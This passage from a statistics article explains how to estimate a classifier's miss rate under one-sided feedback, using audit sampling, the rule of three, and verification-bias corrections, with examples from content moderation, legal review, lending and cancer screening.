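Labelling only the positives that the classifier flags violates the random-labelling assumption as badly as possible, because flagged positives are certain to get a label and missed ones never do. The estimated miss rate is therefore 0%, and more months of confirmed flags only narrow the confidence interval around it.

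A source that contains only misses produces the opposite error. If a bank blocks every payment that its classifier flags, customers will dispute only fraudulent payments that went through. Every confirmed dispute is a miss, so the formula gives a miss rate of 100%. The source has to be one that can include positives whether or not the classifier caught them.

Mixed sources are harder to spot. Suppose an operator builds a test set from 400 of its own confirmed flags and 100 positives from an independent source, and the classifier missed 40 of those 100. The miss rate is 40 / 500, or 8%, across the whole test set, but 40% among the independent cases. The operator therefore needs to record how each positive was found and leave out those that reviewers found only because of a flag.

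### Estimating prevalence from unlabelled cases

Positive-unlabelled learning can also be used to estimate prevalence, which the operator could combine with the number of caught positives to get the miss rate. Under Elkan and Noto's assumption, prevalence is the share of all cases that have a positive label, divided by *c*. In a simulation with 500 positives and 1,000 negatives, they labelled 20% of the positives and estimated *c* at 0.193, close to the true 0.2. That implies a prevalence of 34.6%, compared with the true 33.3%.

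They estimated *c* by averaging the output of the labelled-versus-unlabelled classifier over known positives. Their derivation assumes that each of these cases is certain to be positive given its features. If positives and negatives can have the same features, the average is below *c* even with a perfectly trained classifier, and the estimate of prevalence is too high.

The known positives may also come from a separate collection rather than from the same stream of cases. The analyst then has a sample of positives and an unlabelled sample that mixes positives and negatives in an unknown proportion. *Mixture Proportion Estimation and PU Learning* (2021) notes that the data don't determine this proportion without further assumptions, because there is no sample of negatives.

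A simple example shows why. Suppose that 80% of known positives contain a web link, and that 10% of all cases do. Prevalence can't exceed 12.5%, because the positives alone would then contain more links than there are. But any lower value also fits:

| Prevalence | Share of all cases that are positives with a link | Share of negatives with a link |
|---|---|---|
| 12.5% | 10% | 0% |
| 5% | 4% | 6.3% |
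| 1% | 0.8% | 9.3% |
| 0% | 0% | 10% |

*Rethinking Class-Prior Estimation for Positive-Unlabeled Learning* (2020) gives the general argument that an analyst can always move some of the supposed positives into the unknown negative class without changing the overall mixture, so if one prevalence fits, every smaller one does too.

Researchers usually get a single answer by assuming irreducibility, which means that the distribution of negatives is not a mixture containing the distribution of positives. Under this assumption, no negative in the example contains a link, so prevalence is 12.5%. *Estimating the class prior and posterior from noisy positives and unlabeled data* (2016) describes this approach as choosing the prevalence that makes the two classes as different as possible. The estimator in *Class Proportion Estimation with Application to Multiclass Anomaly Rejection* (2013) converges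 to the largest value that fits, which is the true prevalence only if irreducibility holds.

If it doesn't hold, the largest value is still an upper bound on prevalence, provided the known positives are representative. But the bound has to be very low to be useful. In the running example, a bound of 12.5% still allows a miss rate of 99.6%. A bound of 0.1% would limit the miss rate to 50%, but the operator would need a feature that appears in 80% of positives and only 0.08% of all cases. An operator who knew of one would probably already be using it to flag cases.

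Using the classifier's own confirmed flags as the known positives also fails, because they don't represent the positives it missed. All of them score above the cut-off, and all unflagged cases score below it. If the score is among the features, no share of the unflagged cases can match the distribution of the known positives. The estimated upper bound on the share of positives among unflagged cases is then 0%, even if thousands of them are positive.

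Newer methods replace irreducibility with other assumptions. *Mixture Proportion Estimation and Weakly-supervised Kernel Test for Conditional Independence* (2026) assumes that features are independent of each other within each class, and provides ways to test this without labelled cases. *Modeling positive and unlabeled data with a generalized additive density ratio model* (2025) instead restricts how the ratio between the two classes' distributions can vary with the features. These methods help when some negatives closely resemble positives. But an operator who has representative positives can estimate the miss rate directly from them, without knowing the prevalence.

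### Recovering other measures of performance

Prevalence matters more for measures that involve negatives. Without confirmed negatives, researchers often treat every unlabelled case as negative when they test a classifier. Jain and colleagues show how this can change a result, using eight cases that include three labelled positives and one hidden positive with the second-highest score. The area under the ROC curve (AUC), where 1 is perfect, is 0.80 if the hidden positive counts as a negative and 0.94 with the correct labels.

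In Jain and colleagues' example, treating unlabelled cases as negative makes the classifier look worse than it is, because hidden positives can have high scores and the classifier gets no credit for ranking them correctly. Under one-sided feedback, the same practice makes the classifier look better than it is. In the running example, reviewers have checked every case above the cut-off, so any hidden positives are below it, where they count as true negatives.

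Jain and colleagues derive formulas that correct the ranking score, the false positive rate and precision, given the share of positives among the unlabelled cases and the share of mistaken labels among the labelled ones. They tested the formulas on twelve public datasets by hiding most of the known labels and comparing the corrected scores with the true ones. They picked the labelled positives at random, so the random-labelling assumption held by design.

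With the true shares, the corrected ranking scores were close to the real ones, even when a quarter of the labelled positives were actually negatives. Using shares estimated from the data made no significant difference overall. However, corrections based on estimated shares became less accurate as the errors in the estimates grew, and they tended to overstate the classifiers' performance.

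## Checking a random sample of unflagged cases

The most direct way for an operator to learn about missed cases is to draw a random sample of unflagged cases, called an audit sample, and have reviewers determine their true labels. The operator doesn't need to know which kinds of cases the classifier tends to miss, because every unflagged case has the same chance of selection.

More work on the flagged cases can't replace a random sample of unflagged ones. In *Finite-Sample Coverage Audits for High-Recall Candidate Generation*, Anthony and Salehzadeh Nobari (2026) prove that labels from flagged cases alone can't guarantee that the number of misses is any lower than in the worst case, where every unflagged case is positive.

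### The rule of three

Suppose reviewers check *n* randomly drawn unflagged cases and find no positives. Let *p* be the false omission rate, the share of all unflagged cases that are positive. One randomly drawn case is harmless with probability 1 − *p*, so all *n* are harmless with probability (1 − *p*)^*n*. The 95% upper limit is the value of *p* at which such a clean sample would have only a 5% chance of occurring:

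(1 − *p*)^*n* = 0.05, so *p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*).

Taking logarithms gives *n* × ln(1 − *p*) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. For small *p*, ln(1 − *p*) is almost exactly −*p*, so the limit is about 3/*n*. An operator who follows this procedure repeatedly will set the limit below the true rate in at most 5% of audits.

*Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) recommends the formula to surgeons for complications they haven't yet seen in a series of operations. It credits the formula to Hanley and gives it for series of more than 30 operations. After 100 operations with no injuries, a surgeon can rule out an injury rate above 3%, but not a rate of 2%.

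### From a clean sample to a miss rate

In the running example, the classifier caught 500 positives and left 999,000 cases unflagged. If an audit of 3,000 randomly chosen unflagged cases finds no positives, it puts the false omission rate at no more than 0.1%. But 0.1% of 999,000 is about 1,000 missed cases, so the miss rate could still be as high as 67% (1,000 of 1,500 positives).

| Clean checks | False omission rate at most | Missed cases at most | Miss rate at most |
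|---|---|---|---|
| 300 | 1% | 9,990 | 95% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 999 | 67% |
| 6,000 | 0.05% | 500 | 50% |
| 30,000 | 0.01% | 100 | 17% |
| 54,000 | 0.0056% | 55 | 10% |
| 114,000 | 0.0026% | 26 | 5% |

To show a miss rate of *t* or less, the operator needs about 3 × (U / TP) × (1 − *t*) / *t* clean checks, where U is the number of unflagged cases and TP the number of confirmed positives. For a target of 10%, that is 3 × 1,998 × 9, or about 54,000. (The exact figure is nearer 52,000, because reviewers never draw the same case twice.)

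The formula depends on the ratio of unflagged cases to caught positives, not on the volume of cases. If every month resembles the running example, a year has twelve times as many cases but the same ratio. The operator can therefore check 4,500 cases a month and, if all 54,000 cases checked over the year are harmless, put the miss rate for the whole year at 10% or less. However, the limit for any single month is much looser.

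A classifier also has to be much better than the target to have a good chance of passing. If it missed 26 positives in the running example, its miss rate would be about 5%, but a sample of 54,000 would have only a 24% chance of containing no positives. With 5 misses, a rate of 1%, the chance would be 76%. The 3 in the rule rises to about 4.7 if reviewers find one positive and 6.3 if they find two. Finding one positive in a sample of 3,000 therefore raises the upper limit on the miss rate from 67% to 76%.

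Anthony and Salehzadeh Nobari prove that choosing cases more cleverly can't avoid the need for this many labels if the result has to hold wherever the misses are. To rule out *m* or more misses among U unflagged cases when there are none, any valid audit needs on the order of U / *m* labels, even if reviewers choose each case based on earlier results and label all the flagged cases too. Simple random sampling already achieves this rate up to a constant factor.

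The operator also has to settle on the classifier before seeing the audit labels. If engineers use the misses found in an audit to improve the classifier, they need a fresh sample to evaluate the new version, because they have fitted it to the old sample. Stopping early because the sample has shown no misses so far also invalidates the limit, unless the operator planned for this and used a method that allows it.

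When there are too many flagged cases to check, the operator can sample both the flagged and the unflagged cases. *Approximate Recall Confidence Intervals* (Webber, 2012) examines this design for document searches. Suppose reviewers check only 200 of the 1,000 flagged cases and find 100 positives, then check 3,000 unflagged cases and find none. To keep 95% confidence overall, the operator can allow a 2.5% chance of error for each sample. The lower limit on caught positives is then about 429, and the upper limit on misses is about 1,228. The miss rate could be as high as 74%, compared with 67% when reviewers check all the flagged cases.

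### Legal document review

Lawyers have used such samples for decades because a lawsuit can require them to find the relevant documents in a large collection. They call the false omission rate "elusion". According to *Heuristic Stopping Rules For Technology-Assisted Review* (2021), a sample of 2,399 documents is enough to estimate elusion to within 2 percentage points at 95% confidence, which led to an "odd fixation" on that number.

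A margin of 2 percentage points is far too wide when positives are rare. In the running example, 2 points is almost 20,000 cases, and if all of them were missed positives, the miss rate would be 98%. If a random sample of 2,399 unflagged cases contains no positives, the rule of three gives a tighter limit, but that limit still allows a miss rate of 71%.

*An Evaluation of Retrieval Effectiveness for a Full-Text Document-Retrieval System* (Blair and Maron, 1985) is the best-known study of missed documents. The collection held just under 40,000 documents, about 350,000 pages, for the defence of a large corporate lawsuit. Two lawyers wrote 51 requests for information, and two paralegals turned them into searches on STAIRS, an IBM system that found documents containing specified words. The lawyers had said they needed at least 75% of the relevant documents. Each search continued, often through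 several revisions, until the lawyer who had made the request stated in writing that it had found that share.

Blair and Maron then looked for relevant documents that the searches had missed. For most requests, fewer than 2% of the documents were relevant, so a random sample of the whole remainder would have had to be very large. They instead sampled at random from parts of the remainder that they expected to be rich in relevant documents. *Autonomy and Reliability of Continuous Active Learning for Technology-Assisted Review* (2015) explains that they found these parts with broadened versions of the search queries. The lawyers judged the sampled documents without knowing that their own searches had not retrieved them.

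Across the 40 requests for which Blair and Maron calculated results, average precision was 79% and average recall was 20%. Recall on individual requests ranged from 2.8% to 78.7%. The lawyers believed they had found more than three-quarters of the relevant documents. Their confidence is understandable, since they saw only the retrieved documents and most of those were relevant.

The true recall was probably lower. Blair and Maron left out any relevant documents outside the parts they sampled, so 20% is a maximum, subject to sampling error. Like the user reports in *Accounting for Trust and Safety*, their shortcut can show that a search missed a lot, but a high recall estimate would have been weak evidence that the search found most of the relevant documents.

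An audit also has to cover everything the whole process discarded. *The eDiscovery Medicine Show* (2021) gives the example of a review whose three stages find 70%, 80% and 75% of the relevant documents that reach them, so overall recall is 70% × 80% × 75%, or 42%. If lawyers first discard documents that lack certain keywords and then audit only the software that sorts the rest, they will report 80% recall.

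### Posts on Bluesky

Random sampling requires reviewing far fewer cases when positives are fairly common, as they turned out to be on the social network Bluesky. Its moderation service attaches public labels such as "porn", "threat" or "rude" to posts, which allowed outsiders to audit it. For *Characterizing Bluesky Content Moderation Service*, Singh, Jarollahi and colleagues (2026) drew two sets of 1,000 posts from 2025. One contained only posts with a harm label, and the other was a random sample of all posts. Two of the researchers judged every post against Bluesky's policies, and a third settled disagreements.

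They agreed with the service on 83.7% of the labelled posts. In the random set they found 27 harmful posts, of which the service had labelled 6, so recall was 22% and the miss rate 78%. With only 27 harmful posts the estimate is rough, and the 95% confidence interval for the miss rate is about 58% to 91%. Even a 58% miss rate would be poor for a service with such high precision.

The miss rate differed by type of label. Software labels sexual and graphic images, usually within seconds, while human moderators apply labels such as "rude" and "intolerant", often days later. The service caught 6 of the 10 harmful posts in the categories that software labels, and none of the 17 in those that moderators label. By the reasoning behind the rule of three, 0 out of 17 is consistent with a recall of up to 16%. Singh and colleagues explain that moderators usually see only posts that users report or that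 otherwise come to their attention.

The 84% precision figure comes from a labelled set with about 111 posts for each of nine labels, although "porn" alone accounts for about 70% of the labels Bluesky applied. Weighting each label by its actual frequency raises precision to about 95%. The weighting doesn't affect the recall estimate, which comes from the random set.

### Sampling more heavily at high scores

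If positives are rare, most cases in a random sample are obviously harmless. Many classifiers give each case a score, and missed positives often score just below the cut-off for flagging. The operator can sample more heavily from cases just below the cut-off and correct for this by weighting each checked case by one divided by its chance of selection, so a positive that had a 1-in-10 chance of being selected counts as 10 misses.

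Suppose the classifier in the running example missed 500 positives. Of the unflagged cases, 19,000 have fairly high scores and 980,000 have low ones. A random sample of 3,000 unflagged cases would contain only one or two of the misses. The operator instead checks a random 1,900 of the high-scoring cases and 1,100 of the low-scoring ones, so each high-scoring case has a 1-in-10 chance of selection and each low-scoring case has a chance of about 1 in 891.

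If 450 of the misses have high scores, reviewers will find about 45 of them, and the estimate for the high-scoring group will usually be within about 130 of the true 450. That is much better, but the upper limit for the whole pool is still too high to be useful. Even if reviewers check 1,100 low-scoring cases and find no misses, that group could still contain about 2,670, which alone puts the upper limit on the miss rate at 84%.

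Now suppose that 450 of the 500 misses have low scores. Reviewers will find about 5 of the 50 high-scoring misses. They have a 60% chance of finding none of the low-scoring ones, and the estimated miss rate is then about 9%, although the true rate is 50%. If they find one, it counts as 891 misses and the estimate rises to about 65%. The estimated number of misses is right on average over many audits, but any single audit is likely to be far off.

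*Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling* (Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues, 2026) describes a system of this kind that has run daily at Pinterest for over a year. It estimates prevalence, the share of views that go to content that breaks a given rule, rather than a miss rate. Each item's chance of selection is proportional to its number of views multiplied by its risk score plus a small constant. The constant gives even items with negligible scores some chance of selection.

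Every unflagged case must have some chance of being drawn, because no weight can make up for a case that reviewers could never have drawn. *Low-Shot Validation* (2021), which applies weighted sampling to rare categories, imposes the same condition. It also warns that neural networks' scores are often unreliable as probabilities, particularly for rare categories, so an operator can't assume that low-scoring cases are as safe as their scores indicate.

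Pinterest's dashboards show how much the uneven weights reduce precision by reporting the effective sample size, which is the square of the sum of the weights divided by the sum of their squares. In the example above, the 3,000 checks have an effective sample size of only about 1,140 for estimates about the whole pool, because the 1,100 low-scoring cases account for almost all the total weight.

Singh and colleagues took 336 posts that Bluesky's software had labelled and found the most similar unlabelled post for each. Among these look-alikes, they identified 36 harmful posts that the software had missed. For 22 of them, a score that Bluesky's rules use was above 0.55 but below the cut-off. The other 14 had no such score near the cut-off, because the image classifier had rated them highly in categories that the rules ignored. A score-weighted audit would therefore have favoured the 22 but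 not the 14. All 36 resembled posts that the software had caught, so misses unlike those posts could be more common than these figures suggest.

All these methods require the operator to know each case's chance of being selected. *Classifier Performance Estimation with Unbalanced, Partially Labeled Data* (2018) reports simulations in which labelling outliers gave better estimates than labelling at random. But when reviewers choose cases by judgement, the operator has to model how they chose.

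### Job postings labelled by a language model

A targeted sample can find what a check of flagged cases would miss, as an audit of remote-work labels shows. In *Who Is the Regression About?*, Farahat (2026) used a small language model to flag fully remote jobs among 35,618 LinkedIn postings. The model flagged 2,450, and about 95% of these were correct according to the text of the posting, so the labels would have passed an ordinary precision check.

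Employers, however, had marked 4,787 of the postings as remote in a separate field, and the model had flagged only 45% of those. The field isn't a perfect standard either, since about half of the postings that the model missed by this measure don't say where the work takes place, so no one reading the text could have identified them as remote.

Farahat therefore audited 650 postings, both flagged and unflagged. A person and a language model read each one without seeing the salary or the original label. The first 200 readings targeted the classifier's apparent false alarms and misses, and the last 300 concentrated on the parts of the collection where errors would affect the results most. If postings with no information about remote work count as not remote, the audit implies that 12.7% of all postings, or about 4,500, are remote. The classifier correctly flagged about 2,330 of these, roughly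 half, so the recall problem remains when postings are judged by their text rather than by the employer's field.

The largest group was 28,500 unflagged postings without any keyword for remote work. At first, each posting checked in this group represented about 300 others, and the upper limit on the share of remote jobs was 3.3%, or about 940 postings. After more readings, none of the 336 postings checked was remote, which lowered the limit to 0.9%, or about 250 postings. The extra readings mattered because a few hundred missed remote jobs could have changed the results appreciably.

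These misses mattered because they differed from the remote postings the model caught. The model tended to catch short postings that announce remote work at the top and miss long ones that mention it once, and the longer postings were for better-paid jobs. When Farahat used the model's labels to estimate how much more remote jobs pay, the result was almost 40% too low. Removing the misses eliminated the error, but removing the false alarms didn't help. Labelling more postings with the same model wouldn't have helped either, because it would have missed the same kind of posting.

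### Adding an automated judge

Another way to reduce human review is to have a cheaper judge, such as a language model, label many cases and have people check only some of its labels. The judge's labels give a first estimate, and the human labels show how far off it is.

Suppose a judge reads all 999,000 unflagged cases in the running example and marks 1,000 as positive. Reviewers check 200 of these 1,000 and confirm 80, which suggests about 400 misses and a miss rate of at least 44%. Reviewers also need to check cases the judge marked as negative, because the judge can miss positives too. If they check 2,000 of these and find no positives, there could still be about 1,500 more misses, and the miss rate could be as high as 79%. The judge makes misses much easier to find, but showing that few remain still requires checking almost as many cases without finding a positive as it would without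 the judge.

In *Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems*, Li, Hays and colleagues (2026) develop a method of this kind for deciding when to stop testing an AI agent. Their target is the probability that the next session will contain a kind of failure that testers haven't seen yet. This differs from a miss rate because a kind of failure stops counting after its first appearance, even if it remains common.

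In one version of the method, an automated judge labels every session and a random share of sessions also gets a true label. The difference between the two labels corrects the judge's errors. The guarantee holds only if every true failure has at least some fixed positive chance of getting a true label. If testers verified only the failures that the judge reported, they would have the same one-sided feedback as with the classifier, and a kind of failure that the judge never recognised would stay hidden however long they tested.

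Li and colleagues tested the method by resampling about 5,000 recorded sessions of coding agents. The method needed an average of 896 true labels to show that the probability of an unseen kind of failure was below 10%, compared with 3,045 without a judge. But it also needed 8,943 sessions instead of 3,045, because the judge's errors made each session less informative. The judge therefore saves money only if running and judging a session is much cheaper than getting its true label. A second version, which collects true labels when the judge seems uncertain, needed 3,297 true labels and 6,291 sessions, more of both than using no judge.

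The "true" labels in this experiment also came from AI models. GPT-5.6 Sol examined the sessions that an earlier AI judge had given low scores, and all the others counted as free of failures. Any fixed set of labels is adequate for testing the statistics, but these labels don't show how well judges recognise real failures.

A threshold of 10% is also far higher than the rates in the running example. Even if 896 randomly chosen true labels showed that the judge had missed no failures, the rule of three would rule out only miss rates above about 0.3%. Among 999,000 unflagged cases, that rate would mean more than 3,000 misses.

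### When reviewers miss positives

The calculations so far assume that reviewers recognise every positive they see. If they catch only a share *s*, they find positives in an audit at a rate of *s* × *p* rather than *p*. An audit that finds no positives then puts an upper limit of 3/*n* on *s* × *p*, so the upper limit on *p* is 3/*n* divided by *s*.

| Share of positives that reviewers catch | Miss rate at most, after 3,000 clean checks | Clean checks needed to show 10% |
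|---|---|---|
| 100% | 67% | 54,000 |
| 80% | 71% | 67,000 |
| 50% | 80% | 108,000 |

The operator doesn't need to know *s* exactly, because a reliable lower limit on it gives a valid bound. Anthony and Salehzadeh Nobari extend their limit on missed cases in this way. But *s* must describe how well reviewers recognise the positives that the classifier missed, which may be the subtle ones. A reviewer who catches 95% of flagged positives may do much worse on unflagged ones, especially when thousands of harmless cases separate one positive from the next.

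If reviewers caught the same share of positives among flagged and unflagged cases, their errors would not change the estimated miss rate, because they would undercount caught and missed positives by the same factor. The correction is needed when reviewers do worse on unflagged cases, or when they know which cases the classifier flagged and take that as a hint.

Reviewers can also mark harmless cases as positive, and when positives are rare, even a tiny rate of these errors distorts the estimate. Dobi and colleagues, who use language models as reviewers, calculate that if 0.1% of content breaks a rule, a false alarm rate of 0.1% makes about half of the apparent violations wrong. They can correct the measured share by subtracting the false alarm rate *f* and dividing the result by *s* − *f*, where *s* is the share of real violations that the reviewer catches. This requires good estimates of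 *s* and *f*, which they get from cases drawn the same way as the main sample, because a convenient test set may be easier or harder than the real content.

In a small human audit, it is simpler to have a second reviewer check every apparent positive, since there will be few of them. This removes false alarms but does not recover positives among the cases that the first reviewer marked harmless. Finding those requires a second review of cases from that much larger group.

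Reviewers sometimes disagree because the definition is unclear. In the Bluesky audit, the first two reviewers agreed on 91% of posts, but they often couldn't tell whether a reply was hostile because they saw it without the surrounding conversation. In Farahat's audit, the two readers initially agreed on only 67% to 73% of postings. Most of their disagreements were about definitions, such as whether a job with some days at home counts as remote, and a written rule settled these.

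What reviewers know about a case can also influence their labels. Farahat first read 200 of the postings with the salary visible and later reread them without it. When the salary was visible, the share of postings Farahat labeled "remote" rose about three times as steeply with pay. The sample was too small to be conclusive, but hiding information that reviewers don't need is an easy precaution.

### When checking means granting the loan

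A reviewer can reread a document or a post without changing anything, and a call centre can listen to recordings of calls that its software cut off. A bank can't check a refused applicant this way. To include that person in an audit sample, it has to grant the loan and wait to see whether they repay it.

As before, a positive is an applicant who would repay, and a flag is an approval. Suppose 18,000 of the applicants a bank approves repay, and its usual rule would refuse another 10,000. The bank picks 200 of those 10,000 at random and lends to them anyway, and 120 repay. This suggests about 6,000 of the 10,000 would have repaid, so the usual rule has a miss rate of 6,000 / 24,000, or 25%, with a 95% confidence interval of about 23% to 27%. The sample can be this small because positives are common among the refused applicants, but the bank takes the losses on 80 defaults.

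Keswani and colleagues discuss an earlier proposal in which a lender approves everyone at first and uses the outcomes to train a classifier. They doubt that any bank would accept the initial losses from doing this. Their own method spreads the experimental approvals over many rounds, but it aims to train a better classifier and may favour some kinds of applicant over others. A bank that wants to estimate its miss rate from the same loans has to give each applicant it would otherwise refuse some chance of approval, and record that chance.

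## Correcting for selective checking

A bank that records each applicant's chance of approval can later weight the outcomes correctly. Checks on unflagged cases are often less systematic. For example, a doctor orders a biopsy because a patient is worried, or an investigator opens a file on a hunch. The unflagged cases that get true labels this way are not a random sample. Medicine has studied selective verification the longest, because patients who test negative rarely get the definitive test, which may be invasive or expensive.

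### Why leaving out unchecked patients flatters the test

Cronin and Vickers (2008), in *Statistical methods to correct for verification bias in diagnostic studies are inadequate*, give a hypothetical example of 500 people screened for cancer with a scan. An abnormal scan is the flag, and a biopsy provides the true label.

| | Patients | Had a biopsy | Biopsy found cancer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Abnormal scan | 100 | 75 | 50 |
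| Normal scan | 400 | 40 | 5 |

The obvious calculation uses only the 115 patients who had a biopsy. Of the 55 with confirmed cancer, the scan flagged 50, so its sensitivity appears to be 91% and its miss rate 9%.

Biopsies were done on 75% of the patients with abnormal scans and 10% of those with normal scans. If biopsies depend only on the scan result, a cancer that the scan detected is 7.5 times as likely to be included in the calculation as one that it missed. Leaving out the patients who had no biopsy therefore removes most of the missed cancers but only a quarter of the detected ones.

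The same omission makes the scan look worse than it is at identifying healthy people. Of the 60 patients whose biopsies found no cancer, only 35 had normal scans, which gives a specificity (the share of negatives left unflagged) of 58%. Pavlou, Kurtz and Song (2021), in *Diagnostic Accuracy Studies in Radiology*, call this partial verification bias and say it makes sensitivity look too high and specificity too low.

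### The Begg and Greenes correction

Begg and Greenes published the standard correction in 1983. It works because selective checking can distort sensitivity without distorting the share of positives within each row of the table. If doctors choose patients for biopsy based only on the scan result, the 40 checked patients with normal scans are like the other 360. The 5 cancers among the 40 then give a fair estimate of the cancer rate among all 400.

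Let *n*₁ be the number of flagged cases, *v*₁ the number of those that were checked, and *d*₁ the number of positives found. Let *n*₀, *v*₀ and *d*₀ be the same figures for unflagged cases. Then

caught positives ≈ *n*₁ × *d*₁ / *v*₁

missed positives ≈ *n*₀ × *d*₀ / *v*₀

and the miss rate is the second figure divided by the sum of the two.

In the example, the scan caught about 100 × 50 / 75 = 67 cancers and missed about 400 × 5 / 40 = 50. The corrected miss rate is 50 / 117, or 43%, instead of 9%. The correction also raises specificity from 58% to 91%. The scan therefore appears to miss many cancers but raise few false alarms, nearly the opposite of what the uncorrected figures suggested.

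The correction assumes that, among patients with the same test result and the same values of any recorded features the analyst uses, those who get checked are as likely to have the disease as those who don't. Statisticians call the missing labels "missing at random", although the checks themselves needn't be random. According to *Verification problems in diagnostic accuracy studies*, if doctors also use other information when they refer patients, the share of positives within each row becomes unreliable too.

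Recorded features can change the answer a lot. Suppose 100 of the 400 patients with normal scans have a family history of cancer. Doctors biopsied 30 of these and found all 5 cancers, and biopsied 10 of the other 300 and found none. Applying the correction to each group separately gives 100 × 5 / 30 = 17 missed cancers in the first group and none in the second. The miss rate falls from 43% to 20%, although the totals in the table are the same. (Ten clean biopsies are weak evidence about 300 people, so the 20% is itself very uncertain.)

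### Weighting by the chance of a check

The correction can also be written as a weighting, like the one for score-based audits. Each checked case gets a weight of one divided by its chance of being checked. A patient with an abnormal scan had a 75% chance of a biopsy, so each confirmed cancer in that row counts as 1.33. A patient with a normal scan had a 10% chance, so each confirmed cancer in that row counts as 10. The totals are again 67 and 50.

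As in those audits, the weighting fails if some kinds of case have no chance of being checked. Suppose 200 of the patients with normal scans are under 50, and doctors never biopsy anyone that young after a normal scan. All 40 biopsies were among the 200 older patients, where the 5 cancers found imply 25 misses. The weight for the younger patients would be 1 / 0, and there are no biopsy results to apply it to. Between 0 and 200 of them could have cancer, so the overall miss rate could be anywhere from 27% to 77%.

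An analyst who ignored age would still calculate 43% and see no sign of a problem. That figure assumes that cancer is as common among younger patients as among older ones, which no biopsy has tested. When nobody checks any unflagged case, as in the running example, the whole unflagged group is untested in the same way, and the analyst can calculate only the worst-case bounds.

### When a few misses decide the result

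Even when the assumption holds, the correction may rest on very few observed misses. Cronin and Vickers vary the number of cancers among the 40 biopsied patients with normal scans:

| Cancers found among the 40 | Corrected sensitivity | Corrected miss rate |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 57% | 43% |
| 4 | 63% | 37% |
| 3 | 69% | 31% |
| 2 | 77% | 23% |
| 1 | 87% | 13% |
| 0 | 100% | 0% |

In a study of 500 people, one patient's biopsy can change the estimated miss rate by 13 percentage points. The 95% confidence interval for 5 cancers in 40 biopsies is 4% to 27%, and putting those limits into the formula gives a miss rate between about 20% and 62%. The last row is especially misleading because, by the exact version of the rule of three, 40 biopsies that find no cancer are compatible with a cancer rate of up to 7% among patients with normal scans, and therefore with a miss rate of up to about 30%.

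To see how far this affects larger studies, Cronin and Vickers simulated a screening programme with 5,000 people, 10% of whom had the disease. Test scores tended to be higher in people with the disease, with an area under the ROC curve (AUC) of 0.750. The researchers knew everyone's true status, so they could hide most of it, apply the correction, and compare the result with the truth.

The simulated doctors checked about 10% of people overall and were more likely to check those with higher test scores. The chance of being checked was 34% in the highest-scoring tenth of the population and 0.6% in the lowest. Because this chance depended only on the test score, the correction's assumption held exactly.

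Of the 2,500 people who scored below the median, 99 had the disease. Cronin and Vickers counted these as the false negatives. They then repeated the random checking five times on the same 5,000 people:

| Repetition | Checked below the median | Misses among them | Corrected AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50 | 2 | 0.690 |
| 2 | 64 | 4 | 0.852 |
| 3 | 40 | 2 | 0.550 |
| 4 | 61 | 0 | 0.812 |
| 5 | 65 | 3 | 0.790 |

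The corrected AUC ranged from barely better than guessing to quite good, even though the people and their test results stayed the same. A newer correction that uses every distinct score instead of ten groups gave AUCs that varied just as much, from 0.546 to 0.857.

The results swing between repetitions because the correction gives some people very large weights. A diseased person in the lowest tenth of scores has a 0.6% chance of being checked, so if doctors check one, the correction counts that person as about 167 diseased people, in a population that has only about 500. If doctors check no one like that, the correction counts none. In the fifth tenth, just below the median, the chance is 4.1% and each diseased person checked counts as about 24. The result therefore depends on the scores of the observed misses as well as their number, which is why the first and third repetitions could find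 two misses each and still differ by 0.14.

Over 2,000 simulated datasets, the average corrected AUC was 0.758, so the correction had almost no bias. But the middle 95% of results ran from 0.577 to 0.860, compared with 0.728 to 0.774 when everyone was checked. Cronin and Vickers estimate that the 5,000-person study was about as precise as a fully checked study of 100 people. Its 95% confidence intervals were also too narrow, containing the true value only 77% of the time.

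Checking more people helped if the extra checks reached the low scorers. When the researchers raised the share checked to 60% and kept a similar pattern, the middle 95% narrowed to between 0.713 and 0.786. When they checked 60% of people (3,000) but almost never anyone in the lowest three tenths, the range was 0.552 to 0.819, and the intervals contained the true value only 67% of the time. Checking just 10% (around 500) but spreading the checks much more evenly gave a narrower range of 0.677 to 0.820.

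Published studies have the same weakness. Cronin and Vickers discuss a study of a self-collected swab test for cervical cancer in which 122 of 435 participants had the definitive examination. The study reported a corrected sensitivity of 100%, but one missed case would have reduced it to 70%. In a study of the PSA blood test for prostate cancer, the reported AUC for men under 60 was 0.86, and Cronin and Vickers estimate that one additional cancer among men with low PSA would have lowered it to 0.78. A separate trial that biopsied men regardless of PSA level suggests there were well over 100 such cancers.

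The estimate from a heart-scan study with 14,273 participants was much more stable, even though fewer than 2% of the patients with normal scans had the definitive test. The study found 32 misses, and changing that number to 25 or 40 would have moved the estimated sensitivity of 65% by only three percentage points. The stability of the estimate depends much more on the number of misses observed than on the share of unflagged cases checked.

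Resampling the data doesn't solve the problem. The bootstrap, a common way to get a confidence interval, draws many new samples from the original one. If the original contains no misses, neither do the new samples, so they all give a sensitivity of 100%. Another approach, imputation, uses a statistical model to fill in the missing labels. Stahlmann, Reitsma and Zapf (2023), in *Missing values and inconclusive results in diagnostic studies*, report that imputation has proved more robust than direct correction in small samples and when many labels are missing. But it also needs a correct account of why the labels are missing, and a model can't learn what missed cases look like from data with no labelled examples of them.

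### Unrecorded reasons for a check

People usually have reasons for checking an unflagged case, and the database may not contain them. Suppose the doctors in the 500-patient example chose which 40 patients with normal scans to check because they felt a lump, but didn't record it. Those patients were probably more likely than the rest to have cancer. In the extreme case, the 5 cancers found are the only ones among the 400 patients with normal scans, so the true miss rate is 5 / 72, or 7%, but the correction gives 43%.

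The correction would instead understate the miss rate if the patients who agreed to a biopsy were mostly health-conscious people with a low risk of cancer. Stahlmann and colleagues stress that an analyst can't tell from the data why labels are missing. An analyst can test whether recorded features predict who gets checked, but not whether the true label also does, because the unchecked cases have no label.

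The analyst can instead use sensitivity analysis (unrelated to a test's sensitivity) to ask how much the answer would change if the assumption were wrong. Rambachan, Coston and Kennedy (2022), in *Robust Design and Evaluation of Predictive Algorithms under Unobserved Confounding*, let the analyst set limits on how far the rate of positives among unchecked cases may differ from the rate among checked cases with the same recorded features. Their method gives the range of true positive rates, false positive rates and other measures that fit those limits.

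A simple version for the cancer example keeps the 67 caught cancers fixed and varies the assumed cancer rate among the 360 unchecked patients with normal scans. The rate among the 40 patients with normal scans who were checked was 12.5%.

| Cancer rate among the unchecked | Missed cancers | Miss rate |
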